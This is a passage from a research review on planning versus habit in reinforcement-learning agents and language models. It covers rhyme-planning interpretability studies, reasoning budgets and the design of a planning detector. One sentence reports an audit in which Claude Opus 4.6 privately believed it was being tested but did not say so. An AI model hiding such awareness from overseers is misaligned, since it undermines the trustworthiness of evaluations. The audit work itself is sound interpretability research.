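The paper first proves that the best possible policy never uses thought actions. If an agent thinks for $k$ steps before acting, the delay multiplies the value of its action by $\gamma^k$, which is less than 1, so it would do better to take that action at once. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expected a penalty could otherwise keep thinking to put it off.

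An agent that is still learning can benefit from thought actions because it does not yet have the best policy. Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the value of being in situation $s$ with thought state $\tau$, under the agent's current policy. Learning favours a thought that leads to $\tau'$ if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > Q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a$$

The agent must therefore already know how to behave better in some other thought state. It stops thinking when another thought would raise its value too little to make up for the delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each thought has to raise the value by more than about 11%.

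Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent in a corridor with a goal at one end. The agent has two thought states. It always walks away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. Suppose the goal is worth 1, is five moves away, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Walking there directly is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and changing thought state first is worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. But an agent in the first state initially expects 0 from walking, because even after one step towards the goal it would turn around and walk away, so it learns to change thought state first.

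With more training, the agent learns to walk towards the goal in the bad thought state too, starting with the squares nearest the goal. Walking directly is then worth 0.59 whenever the goal is five moves away, and thinking is no longer worthwhile. After four rounds of improvement, the agent thinks only when far from the goal, and after ten it never thinks.

They also trained a network in a small grid. It first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after producing the symbol A and to the upper left corner after producing B. Its new task was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. Symbols fell from about 30% of its actions at first to about 15%, or roughly two per 14-step episode. The trained network produced A, went to the first corner, produced B and went to the second.

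A version that could not produce symbols learned the task much more slowly. It learned to move down two or three times, which made it likely to continue to the lower right corner, so ordinary moves had taken over the role of thoughts. Similarly, a network that paces in Sokoban uses movement for its effect on later computation.

A network can take a thought action without planning. The grid network produced A and B without predicting where either would lead, and each symbol triggered a routine the network had already learned. Its use of symbols declined mainly because it stopped producing unnecessary ones, so the decline is not evidence of habit formation. To identify planning, an experimenter has to find out what a thought computes, as Jensen and colleagues did by comparing successful and unsuccessful rollouts.

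### Two controllers or one policy

Labiosa and Hanna designed their agent with two controllers, and it switches between them. Jensen and colleagues instead propose that model-based computation in the brain repeatedly improves a single policy. An animal can act on that policy without thinking, or after a little or a lot of thought. What looks like habit and what looks like planning would then be the same policy before and after refinement.

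In their maze network, the policy that chooses moves also generates rollouts, and the result of each rollout adjusts the policy that generates the next one. They looked for a similar process in recordings from three rats that had to keep returning to a known location. If replay improves a rat's policy, later replays should reach the goal more often than earlier ones, even while the rat stays still. The third replay in a series did reach the goal more often than the first, relative to chance (p = 0.009). However, the researchers could not rule out that the rats were less likely to start another replay after a successful one, which might explain part of the pattern.

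Some language-model agents also have a single policy. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes an agent that can either write out its reasoning before an action or act directly. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an agent should make a new plan only if the gain it expects over continuing with the old one outweighs the length of the text, the delay and the disruption from changing plans too often.

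Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer an account between these two. Their agent has a default policy $\pi_0$ and a flexible policy $\pi$, produced by two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. Training maximises

$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[\,L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\,]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ is the complexity of the default policy, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the flexible policy departs from it. $\lambda$ sets the weight of these penalties. The default policy has to stay simple, so it learns whatever the agent does most often. The flexible policy can be as complex as needed, but each departure from the default adds a penalty.

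Suppose the best policy is to press a lever only 10% of the time. If the default policy presses it half the time, the departure from the default measures about 0.37. If long practice has raised the default to 90%, the departure measures about 1.76, nearly five times as much. The agent now needs a much larger gain in reward to justify pressing only 10% of the time. It can therefore become less flexible with training even if it never compares the reliability of two controllers.

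In the simulations, an agent trained for longer took longer to stop pressing a lever once rewards no longer depended on pressing. Removing the default policy weakened this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps rats more flexible. In a navigation task, removing the flexible policy made the agent ignore instructions and go to its most frequent destination. On the two-step task, the default policy looked model-free and the flexible one model-based under some settings, but most settings produced a mixture.

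The flexible policy always makes the final choice, so the two policies don't compete for control. Moskovitz and colleagues built in both networks and penalised the complexity of only one, so their results explain how two networks come to specialise, not whether a single network would split in two. The results also don't establish that the flexible policy plans, because the two-step task can't rule out simpler strategies that imitate planning.

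The accounts predict that an experimenter would find different things inside a network. If two controllers compete, the habitual choice should remain readable even when the network follows its plan, much as in the brain scans by Wunderlich and colleagues. If thinking refines a single policy, the first preference should gradually change into the final one, and interrupting the process should produce a partly improved choice. In the Moskovitz theory, the default preference should persist and still influence the final choice.

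The DRC fits the single-policy account best so far. Its plan improves from one computation to the next, and when it acts too soon, it seems to follow an unfinished plan. No one has found a separate habitual proposal in it, but the researchers were looking mainly for plans. A better test would use a level in which a heavily practised push is wrong, and track the network's preference for that push at every tick until it moves.

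## Planning and improvisation in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it has the first line of a rhyming couplet and has to write the second. Researchers call it planning if the model picks the rhyme before it starts the line and writes towards it, and improvisation if it finds a rhyme only at the last word, though the finished couplets can look the same.

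A model that improvises can still adapt each word to a new instruction, so improvisation differs from habit. These studies use "planning" more loosely than the Sokoban studies do. They test whether a model represents a later word and writes towards it, which makes that word a plan, but they mostly don't test whether the model evaluates its options by predicting their consequences.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

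This research began with a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that each stand for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

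When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as we would expect if the model was writing towards a chosen word. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had no effect at other positions.

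Two candidate words were active at once, but the study did not show that the model compared the lines each would lead to. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

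### Planning and improvising in one model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning by two criteria. First, when the model is about to produce a token, its activity must already contain a feature that promotes a particular later token. Second, subtracting that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature promotes a token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation. They leave a case unlabelled if the later token already appears in the prompt or if subtracting the feature turns the output into nonsense.

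They applied the criteria to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Some features represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". Together these features made "habit" more likely, but only when the model reached the last word.

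The model did plan on some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short tasks that the model's instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests, could solve. They could label only 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning task, the model had to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Just before it wrote the first bracket of the formula, a feature was already promoting the "2" in $(n+2)$. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive program that failed the tests.

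The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have helped the model select better plans, without creating the ability to plan. But the sample is small, and the base version may have failed more of the planning tasks because they were harder.

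The criteria can also produce false positives. Changing one token can change the rest of a program, so a later token might disappear even if the model had not planned it. Requiring the feature to promote that token makes this less likely, but some of the features also promoted tokens unrelated to the task.

### "An accountant" and the effect of scale

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning, planning that the model does not write down, by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that fit the later word. Predicting a later word from the model's activity is not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its future tokens, but the model doesn't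 need a plan to produce them.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take account of a noun it has not yet written. All five models were good at producing "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never produced "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model produced it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

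The models that produced "an" had features for the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it on prompts they had failed. Boosting random features did not help. Boosting the noun features while holding all other features fixed had a much weaker effect, so the noun seems to influence the article partly through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an".

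Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, so the plan mattered only when it conflicted with "a", the more common word. The default "a" resembles a habit built by repetition, which a weak plan fails to override. In another test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen-3 models did little of it. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote the second line with little planning until it neared the end. Features marking the end of a line of verse then became active and drew information about the rhyme from the end of the first line.

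To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they generated before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning. In a few couplets, though, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

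Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of text needs its own mechanism. Ordinary training may also reward it too little. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" and can then predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

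### Does planning require a large model?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They measured the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes, then added this difference to the activity at the last word of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When its activity was edited towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

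Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the final rhyme, and asked each model to complete what was left. In every model, the missing word came from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words had helped set up the rhyme. The effect was weaker in small models and stronger after instruction tuning. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models.

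The two teams tested differently whether the new words suited the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the original first line in place, so the old rhyme was still competing with the new one. Maar and colleagues removed that line, which makes a weak effect easier to detect. However, their edit at the last word may work like changing the prompt. If the model processes "wing" as though it were a word like "light", it will write a different line even if it has not chosen a rhyme in advance.

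Maar and colleagues also edited activity at the end of questions and found that all 23 models changed their article to suit the new answer. This is weaker evidence than Hanna and Ameisen's test, which held the other features fixed, because the difference Maar and colleagues added to the activity could contain information about the article as well as the noun.

### Plans a probe can read and plans a model uses

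A rhyme that a probe can detect at the line break may have no effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* with three families of open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest models of all three families, probes at the line break did better than probes at later positions, and the advantage grew with model size. But in ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

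They then ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of copying the activity in every layer at that position.

| Model | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the line break |
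|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Copying a single layer's activations there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. The last word of the first line lost most of its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break gained influence. Five attention heads, components that copy information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect. The other models kept using the rhyme word while writing the second line, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break.

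The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Gemma-3-27B differed greatly from the other models. Maar and colleagues also found that edits at the line break had a pronounced effect only in this model and Gemma2 9B. Even in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui tested only whether the stored information controlled the rhyme, which counts as forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Ma and Rui did not test whether the model chose its earlier words to suit the rhyme.

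In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), models generated a series of random samples. The models' activity predicted the next few tokens but little beyond that, and the predictions became more accurate as the series grew. This could mean the models were forming a plan, but a model that had merely settled into a pattern would also become easier to predict.

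### Written reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it writes becomes part of its input. This resembles the maze network that received the results of its own rollouts. The hidden computation before each token is limited to a fixed number of layers, but written reasoning can continue for as long as it takes to solve the problem.

To decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a long list, a model can write down a running count, which requires only a small update at each step. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the counting within its layers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models answering this question without written reasoning did little better than chance. When a model did write out its reasoning, a probe could not predict the final answer until the model had counted the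 last digit, when the probe's accuracy jumped from about 50% to more than 90%. The model was therefore working out the answer as it wrote.

On easier tasks, a probe could sometimes roughly predict the answer from the start. Xu and colleagues used such signals to decide when the model could skip written reasoning. The model skipped it in up to 16.2% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy, so some written reasoning adds little to what the model can do without it.

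Engineers can also train hidden look-ahead into a model. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) made a model pause at selected points and feed its internal activity back into itself several times before writing the next token. They trained these hidden steps to predict later tokens. The model solved 35.5% of full-size Sudoku puzzles. A standard model solved 12.5%, as did a model with extra pauses but no look-ahead training, so the gain did not come from the extra computation alone.

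### An agent before and after reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it try to reach a goal one move at a time. They trained probes on the model's hidden activity just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished, to compare the activity at these two points.

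Before the agent reasoned, a probe of its activity could identify what was in each square of the map with about 75% accuracy. Afterward, this fell to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe predicted better from the activity before reasoning, but it got all five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

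Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the agent's internal activity from representing the wider map towards representing its next move. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has stopped planning, because the longer plan may have moved into the written text, where the agent can still consult it. The probes read only a few tokens, so they would miss a plan stored elsewhere. They were also small neural networks, used because a linear probe recovered the map much less well, and they may have computed part of the map themselves instead of reading it from the agent's activity.

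The researchers could not show that the agent used the information the probes decoded. Copying the activity produced by a changed map into a single layer at the probed tokens did not change the agent's moves. Its moves changed only when they copied every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the map or at the token just before the move.

One behavioural result does look like habit. Some grids had a key but no door, so the key was worthless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the agent may instead have misunderstood what the key was worth, which is also a possible explanation when a rat keeps pressing a lever for devalued food.

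### Deciding how long to reason

Some systems choose how much to reason because engineers built that choice into them. In *Beyond Fast and Slow*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to send each question to a model that answers at once, one that reasons briefly, one that reasons at length, or one that uses tools. The controller earns less reward if it picks a more elaborate option than the question needs. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) puts the choice inside one model by training only the first token, which determines whether the model starts to reason.

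The agent in *Learning When to Plan* comes closest to having a learned switch between planning and acting. It plays a survival game, and training penalizes it for the length of each plan it writes. In tests of a larger model without this training, planning at intervals worked better than planning at every step or never planning. But an agent that doesn't write a new plan may still be following its old one, so it isn't necessarily acting from habit.

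These systems can learn to reason more on harder problems. The model in *When2Think* (2026) chose to reason on a larger share of problems as difficulty increased within one set of mathematics questions, and it reasoned on every problem in two harder sets. It may have been responding to uncertainty about the answer, or it may have learned which kinds of question usually need reasoning. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the model's uncertainty while keeping the type of question the same.

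Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested directly whether reasoning models take into account how much a question is worth and how much reasoning it needs. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single limit on total reasoning for each exam. The models could see each question's points and answer in any order. The table shows how strongly the amount of reasoning on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and points.

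| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | -0.17 | -0.38 | -0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used less of their budget on the later ones, with little regard for points. They reasoned longer on difficult questions, but less so as the exams got longer and the budget tighter. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models keep going once they have started a hard problem, rather than deciding in advance that it deserves more effort. When told to plan their use of the budget, the models spread their reasoning more evenly but did not direct it towards questions worth more points. People in the stakes experiments, by contrast, planned more when a choice was worth more and planning could improve it.

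Models may also continue after further reasoning has stopped being useful. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and models on the same visual puzzles. Models tended to reason longer on the puzzles that took people longer. But within the same puzzle, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models spent longer on failed ones. People may have given up when success looked unlikely, as the cost rule recommends. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the result for models compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model.

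Gemma-2-2B is the best candidate for a switch involving hidden planning. On code, it alternated between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it planned, and they did not test whether its uncertainty affected this. Saving time is an unlikely reason for the switching because the model, like some other networks, does a fixed amount of computation. Hanna and Ameisen's account offers a simpler explanation. If a model learns separate planning mechanisms for different kinds of text, it will plan where it has learned one and improvise elsewhere, without any arbitration between the two.

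## Building and checking a detector for planning

Researchers found planning and improvisation in language models by analyzing one output at a time. A detector would have to estimate routinely, for each action, how much planning determined it. Outcome devaluation is the natural starting point, but the test has to be adapted to work on a network.

### Devaluing an outcome for a machine

A rat finds out that a food has lost its value by eating it and feeling sick. Suppose an experimenter freezes a Sokoban network's weights, then changes the game so that pushing a box onto a target earns nothing. The network draws its action $a_t$ from probabilities that depend only on its weights $\theta$ and the inputs $o$ it has received so far:

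$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The reward is not one of the network's inputs, so changing it leaves the action probabilities the same and the network keeps pushing boxes. It would do so whether it planned every move or acted purely from habit, so we can't tell which it does from its failure to adjust.

The experimenter therefore has to give the network a way to detect the change. A network that receives its last reward as an input can learn the new value within an episode, provided it encounters the outcome without performing the action that usually earns it. If the input includes a label for each outcome's value, and those labels varied during training, the experimenter can change the label. Otherwise the experimenter has to resume training for a while with the trained action unavailable, just as the lever is absent while the rat learns to dislike the food.

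Resuming training is the riskiest method, because an update that lowers the value of the outcome may also weaken the action directly. One remedy, based on Adams and Dickinson's control group, is to devalue the earned outcome in one copy of the network and a different outcome in a second copy, using the same number of updates, and then compare how often the two copies perform the original action. Offering each copy both outcomes before the test also helps. If a copy still takes the devalued outcome, it has not learned the new value, and its later behaviour can't be used to tell whether it acts from habit.

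In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber described a fuller design for testing two theories of compulsive behaviour. In one, compulsive people have weak goal-directed control because they have a poor record of which response earns which outcome. In the other, repetition has made a direct pathway from cue to response too strong.

The experimenter starts with identical copies of an agent that earns rewards for responding to cues, and trains one copy briefly and another at length. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and tests the agent without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether the agent has learned which response earns which outcome, and whether silencing the pathway from cue to response makes it sensitive to the devaluation again.

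| Test of an agent that keeps responding | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or extended training | Keeps responding after either | Keeps responding only after extended training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Still keeps responding | Adjusts to the devaluation |

A language model could produce the excess-habit pattern in the first two rows because its training text describes how habits work. Schulz and Scheuber would check this by asking models from other developers to predict the results, and by giving an untrained copy a written description of the training history. If that copy behaves the same way, the description alone was enough to produce the pattern. The silencing test avoids this problem because it changes the network but not its input. However, it requires an agent whose habit and goal-directed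 components the experimenter can already tell apart, and nobody has found such separate components in the Sokoban networks.

Schulz and Scheuber report no results from their proposed design, and nobody else seems to have published a run of it. The nearest experiment is the overtraining simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues. For between 100 and 2,000 trials, their agent chose between a lever that gave a reward of 1 half the time and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, the lever gave nothing, while leisure gave 0.6 on average in one version and still gave 0.1 in the other. The researchers measured lever pressing only at the end of those 750 trials, after the agent had had many chances to learn from unrewarded presses. The simulation also changed what the lever produced, not the value of the reward, so it tested omission and contingency degradation rather than outcome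 devaluation.

### Six measurements on one network

Even a well-run devaluation test can't distinguish planning from methods that mimic it, such as the successor representation, so a detector needs several measurements that fail in different ways.

| Measurement | Sign of planning | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a reward | The network adjusts without feedback on the action | A successor representation or a lookup for each goal | A planner that has no way of detecting the new value |
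| Change a transition away from the starting point | It chooses a different first move back at the start | A routine response to a kind of change that was common in training | A planner whose model is fixed in its weights |
| Cut computation | It does worse where the obvious move is wrong | General damage from running the network in an unfamiliar way | A plan so short that the remaining computation is enough |
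| Add computation | It does better on the same problems | Extra time to take in the input or update its memory | A planner that has already finished, or that finds its own time by pacing |
| Track a decoded plan | The plan changes quickly and improves before the network acts | A forecast that sharpens as a habitual choice settles | A plan in a form that the probe can't read |
| Edit the decoded plan | Behaviour follows the new plan over several moves | An edit to the next action instead of the plan | An edit that the rest of the network's activity contradicts |

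A test that cuts computation needs a control, because almost any network does worse with fewer steps than it had in training. One control is to build pairs of similar-looking levels where the obvious first push is safe in one and fatal in the other. Suppose the success rate falls by 30 percentage points on the fatal levels and by 8 on the safe ones. The 8 points probably reflect general damage, and the other 22 may come from lost planning. The same pairs can serve as a control in tests that add computation.

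Even with this control, an agent that gains little from extra computation may still be planning. One network's gain on medium Sokoban levels shrank late in training, although the network still planned.

Networks also differ in skill, which makes raw gains and losses hard to compare. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with a similar problem by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

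$$GD = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return from random choices}}{\text{return from full use of its abilities} - \text{return from random choices}}$$

In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy ruler and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model builds 18 cm, and it could have built 19 cm if it had measured as accurately as it does when measuring is its only task. Its score is then (18 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.75. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task.

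This score distinguishes a network that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. It does not show how the network chooses. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about another of their measures, the number of times a model measures a block before it answers. A language model can get stuck repeating its last output, so a high count could result from a loop as easily as from deliberate effort. A count of thinking steps has the same weakness.

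To track a decoded plan, the experimenter should hold the agent still and keep its input constant, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. Any change in the plan then comes from the network's own computation. A useful record includes both how many squares of the plan change at each tick and how well the plan matches a good solution, because a plan that flickers between two routes changes quickly without getting better. A planner that finished several moves ago will show no change, so this measurement has to be paired with an edit.

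An edit can fail because it changes too little of the network. In Gemma-3-27B, the language model that stored its rhyme at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time, with no measurable effect. Replacing the top three heads together also did almost nothing, but replacing the top five switched 46% of the second lines to the other rhyme. Testing only single heads would have wrongly suggested that the line break played no part.

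### Calibration on agents with recorded planning

Testing a detector on agents whose planning is on record shows how often it is wrong. Labiosa and Hanna's agent suits this because its choice between reacting and planning is explicit. The version that always reacts gives the detector's false-alarm rate, and the version that always plans gives its miss rate. The learned version tests whether the detector can follow a mixture of the two, which varies a lot between tasks. When pushing boxes, the agent used long plans for 55.6% of its choices and never short ones. On the continuous navigation task, it used short plans for 80% of its choices and never long ones. A detector tuned to long plans could therefore do well on box pushing but miss most of the planning in navigation.

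The experimenter should also label each move in the records as reacting, searching or carrying out an earlier plan. A reactive choice covers only one move, but the agent follows a plan for many moves without searching again. If a plan lasts 15 moves and the agent picks plans and reactions equally often, 15 of every 16 moves follow a plan, but the agent searches only before the first of each 15. Without a separate label for carrying out a plan, a detector of search would appear to miss most planned moves.

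The hardest case for a behavioural detector is the experiment in which the reactive policy kept learning from the planner. By the end, the agent had stopped planning but had learned to copy the planner's moves. A detector that treats good moves as a sign of planning would still report planning. The experimenter can use the record of when the planner fell out of use to check whether the detector's estimate falls at the same time.

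Labiosa and Hanna's planner is an ordinary search program outside the neural networks, so their agent is useful only for calibrating the behavioural measurements. The maze network of Jensen and colleagues is more useful for probes and edits, because its rollouts are recorded and their results change its internal activity. But the network receives those results as an extra input. A probe could score perfectly by detecting that input, and would then be useless on a network that plans without one. Some of the training examples should therefore contain rollout inputs with uninformative results, so that the probe has to detect the effect of the results on the choice.

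The calibration set also needs agents that behave like planners without planning, such as one that uses a successor representation trained on the same mazes. Otherwise the detector learns to tell planning from clumsy behaviour, which is much easier.

After setting the thresholds, the experimenter should fix them and test the detector on tasks and training runs not used for calibration. Labiosa and Hanna ran each experiment 30 times from different random starts on five tasks. One could calibrate on 20 runs of each of four tasks, then test on the other 10 runs of the fifth. Holding back random moves isn't enough, because neighbouring moves in an episode are so alike that the detector will effectively have seen the test already. The margin of error should also reflect the number of separate cases. Ma and Rui generated 100 lines for their best single-layer edit, but from only five pairs of prompts,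 so they calculated the uncertainty over pairs, which gave a range of 48% to 78% around their 63% success rate.

The error rates matter most when planning is rare. Suppose an agent plans on 100 of 1,000 moves, and a measurement flags 90% of the planned moves and 10% of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If the experimenter also requires agreement from a second measurement with the same error rates and independent errors, 81 correct alarms and 9 false ones remain. If the two measurements always fail together, half the alarms are still false. Tracking a plan and editing it can easily fail together when both depend on the same probe, so it makes sense to pair the edit with a changed transition, which needs no probe.

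A detector that works well on these agents might still fail on a network that learned to plan without a built-in planner. The Sokoban networks offer a partial check. Edits to these networks have shown that their plans affect their moves, but nobody has a record of which moves they planned.

### Finding the moment of a switch

To find a switch between habit and planning, the detector has to score every move, and the experimenter has to look for the point where the scores change. A label such as "this network plans in Sokoban" doesn't specify when the network plans.

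Suppose the planning scores for eight moves are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. Fitting them with a single average of 0.5 gives a total squared error of 0.52. If we allow the average to change once, the best place is after the fourth move, where averages of 0.25 and 0.75 reduce the total to 0.02. Changing one move earlier gives 0.18, and one move later gives 0.26. A second average improves the fit a little even when there is no switch, so the experimenter should accept a switch only if the improvement is much larger than it is in runs without a switch. A steady slope is worth fitting too, since some switches are gradual.

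A detector has to locate the switch within each episode before any averaging. If ten episodes each contain an abrupt switch at a different move, their average score will look like a gradual change. Smoothing causes a similar problem, because a score averaged over ten moves can't be used to date a switch to within one or two moves.

Networks can be tested more directly than animals because they can be copied mid-task. At each move, the experimenter copies the network in its current state, edits the plan in the copies and lets them act, while the original continues undisturbed. If the edit changes the next action in 40 of 50 copies at every move up to the twelfth, and in only 5 of 50 after that, the plan probably stopped determining the action around move 12. Alternatively, only one sensible action may have remained, so the comparison should use moves where at least two sensible actions were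 available. A habit would be more likely if a practised action took over at that point while the plan could still be read and pointed to a different action.

Theories of arbitration predict when such changes should happen. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of the neuroscience of decision-making, describes animals that return to deliberation after an unannounced change in rewards, then go back to habit once they have learned the new rewards. To look for this in a network, an experimenter can change the rewards at a random moment and check whether the planning score rises soon afterwards and later falls. Some episodes should contain a surprise that doesn't affect the best action, such as a change of colour, because the score might respond to anything unusual.

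A search for change points in behaviour alone could also detect a switch in the ForageWorld agents, even though their move from exploring to revisiting may come from a single fixed rule. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the agents preferred food patches they had visited recently and that had yielded more food, so the rule might weigh only recency and yield.

To find when the switch happens during training, the experimenter compares saved copies of the network. A probe trained on the final copy may fail on an early one because the network stored the same information differently. The experimenter therefore has to train a new probe for each copy, using the same amount of data, and repeat the edits. If probes can read the plan from 10 million moves of training onwards but edits work only from 20 million, then 20 million is the better estimate of when the switch happened.

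### What probes can't find

A linear probe can detect only the features its designer chose to test for. The Sokoban probes tested for the direction in which each box would leave each square. If a network planned in larger units, such as "empty the left corridor first", those probes might find nothing. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that there is none, particularly in language models, where nobody has a full list of what a plan might be about.

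Some newer methods don't need such a list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, the other reconstructs the activity from that description alone, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The same method might reveal a planned step that nobody had thought to look for.

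However, the training rewards descriptions only for helping the second copy, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. A description that mentions a plan is best treated as a suggestion for what to edit.

Another tool, the "J++ lens", reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

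A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. Ma and Rui point out that the rhyme may be present at a line break only because the model copied it from the previous word. The probe can also learn a shortcut from its training examples. If levels with a box in the left corner usually have the same solution, a probe can predict the solution from the corner alone. Testing it on new levels where that link doesn't hold will reveal this.

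### Written reasoning as a monitor

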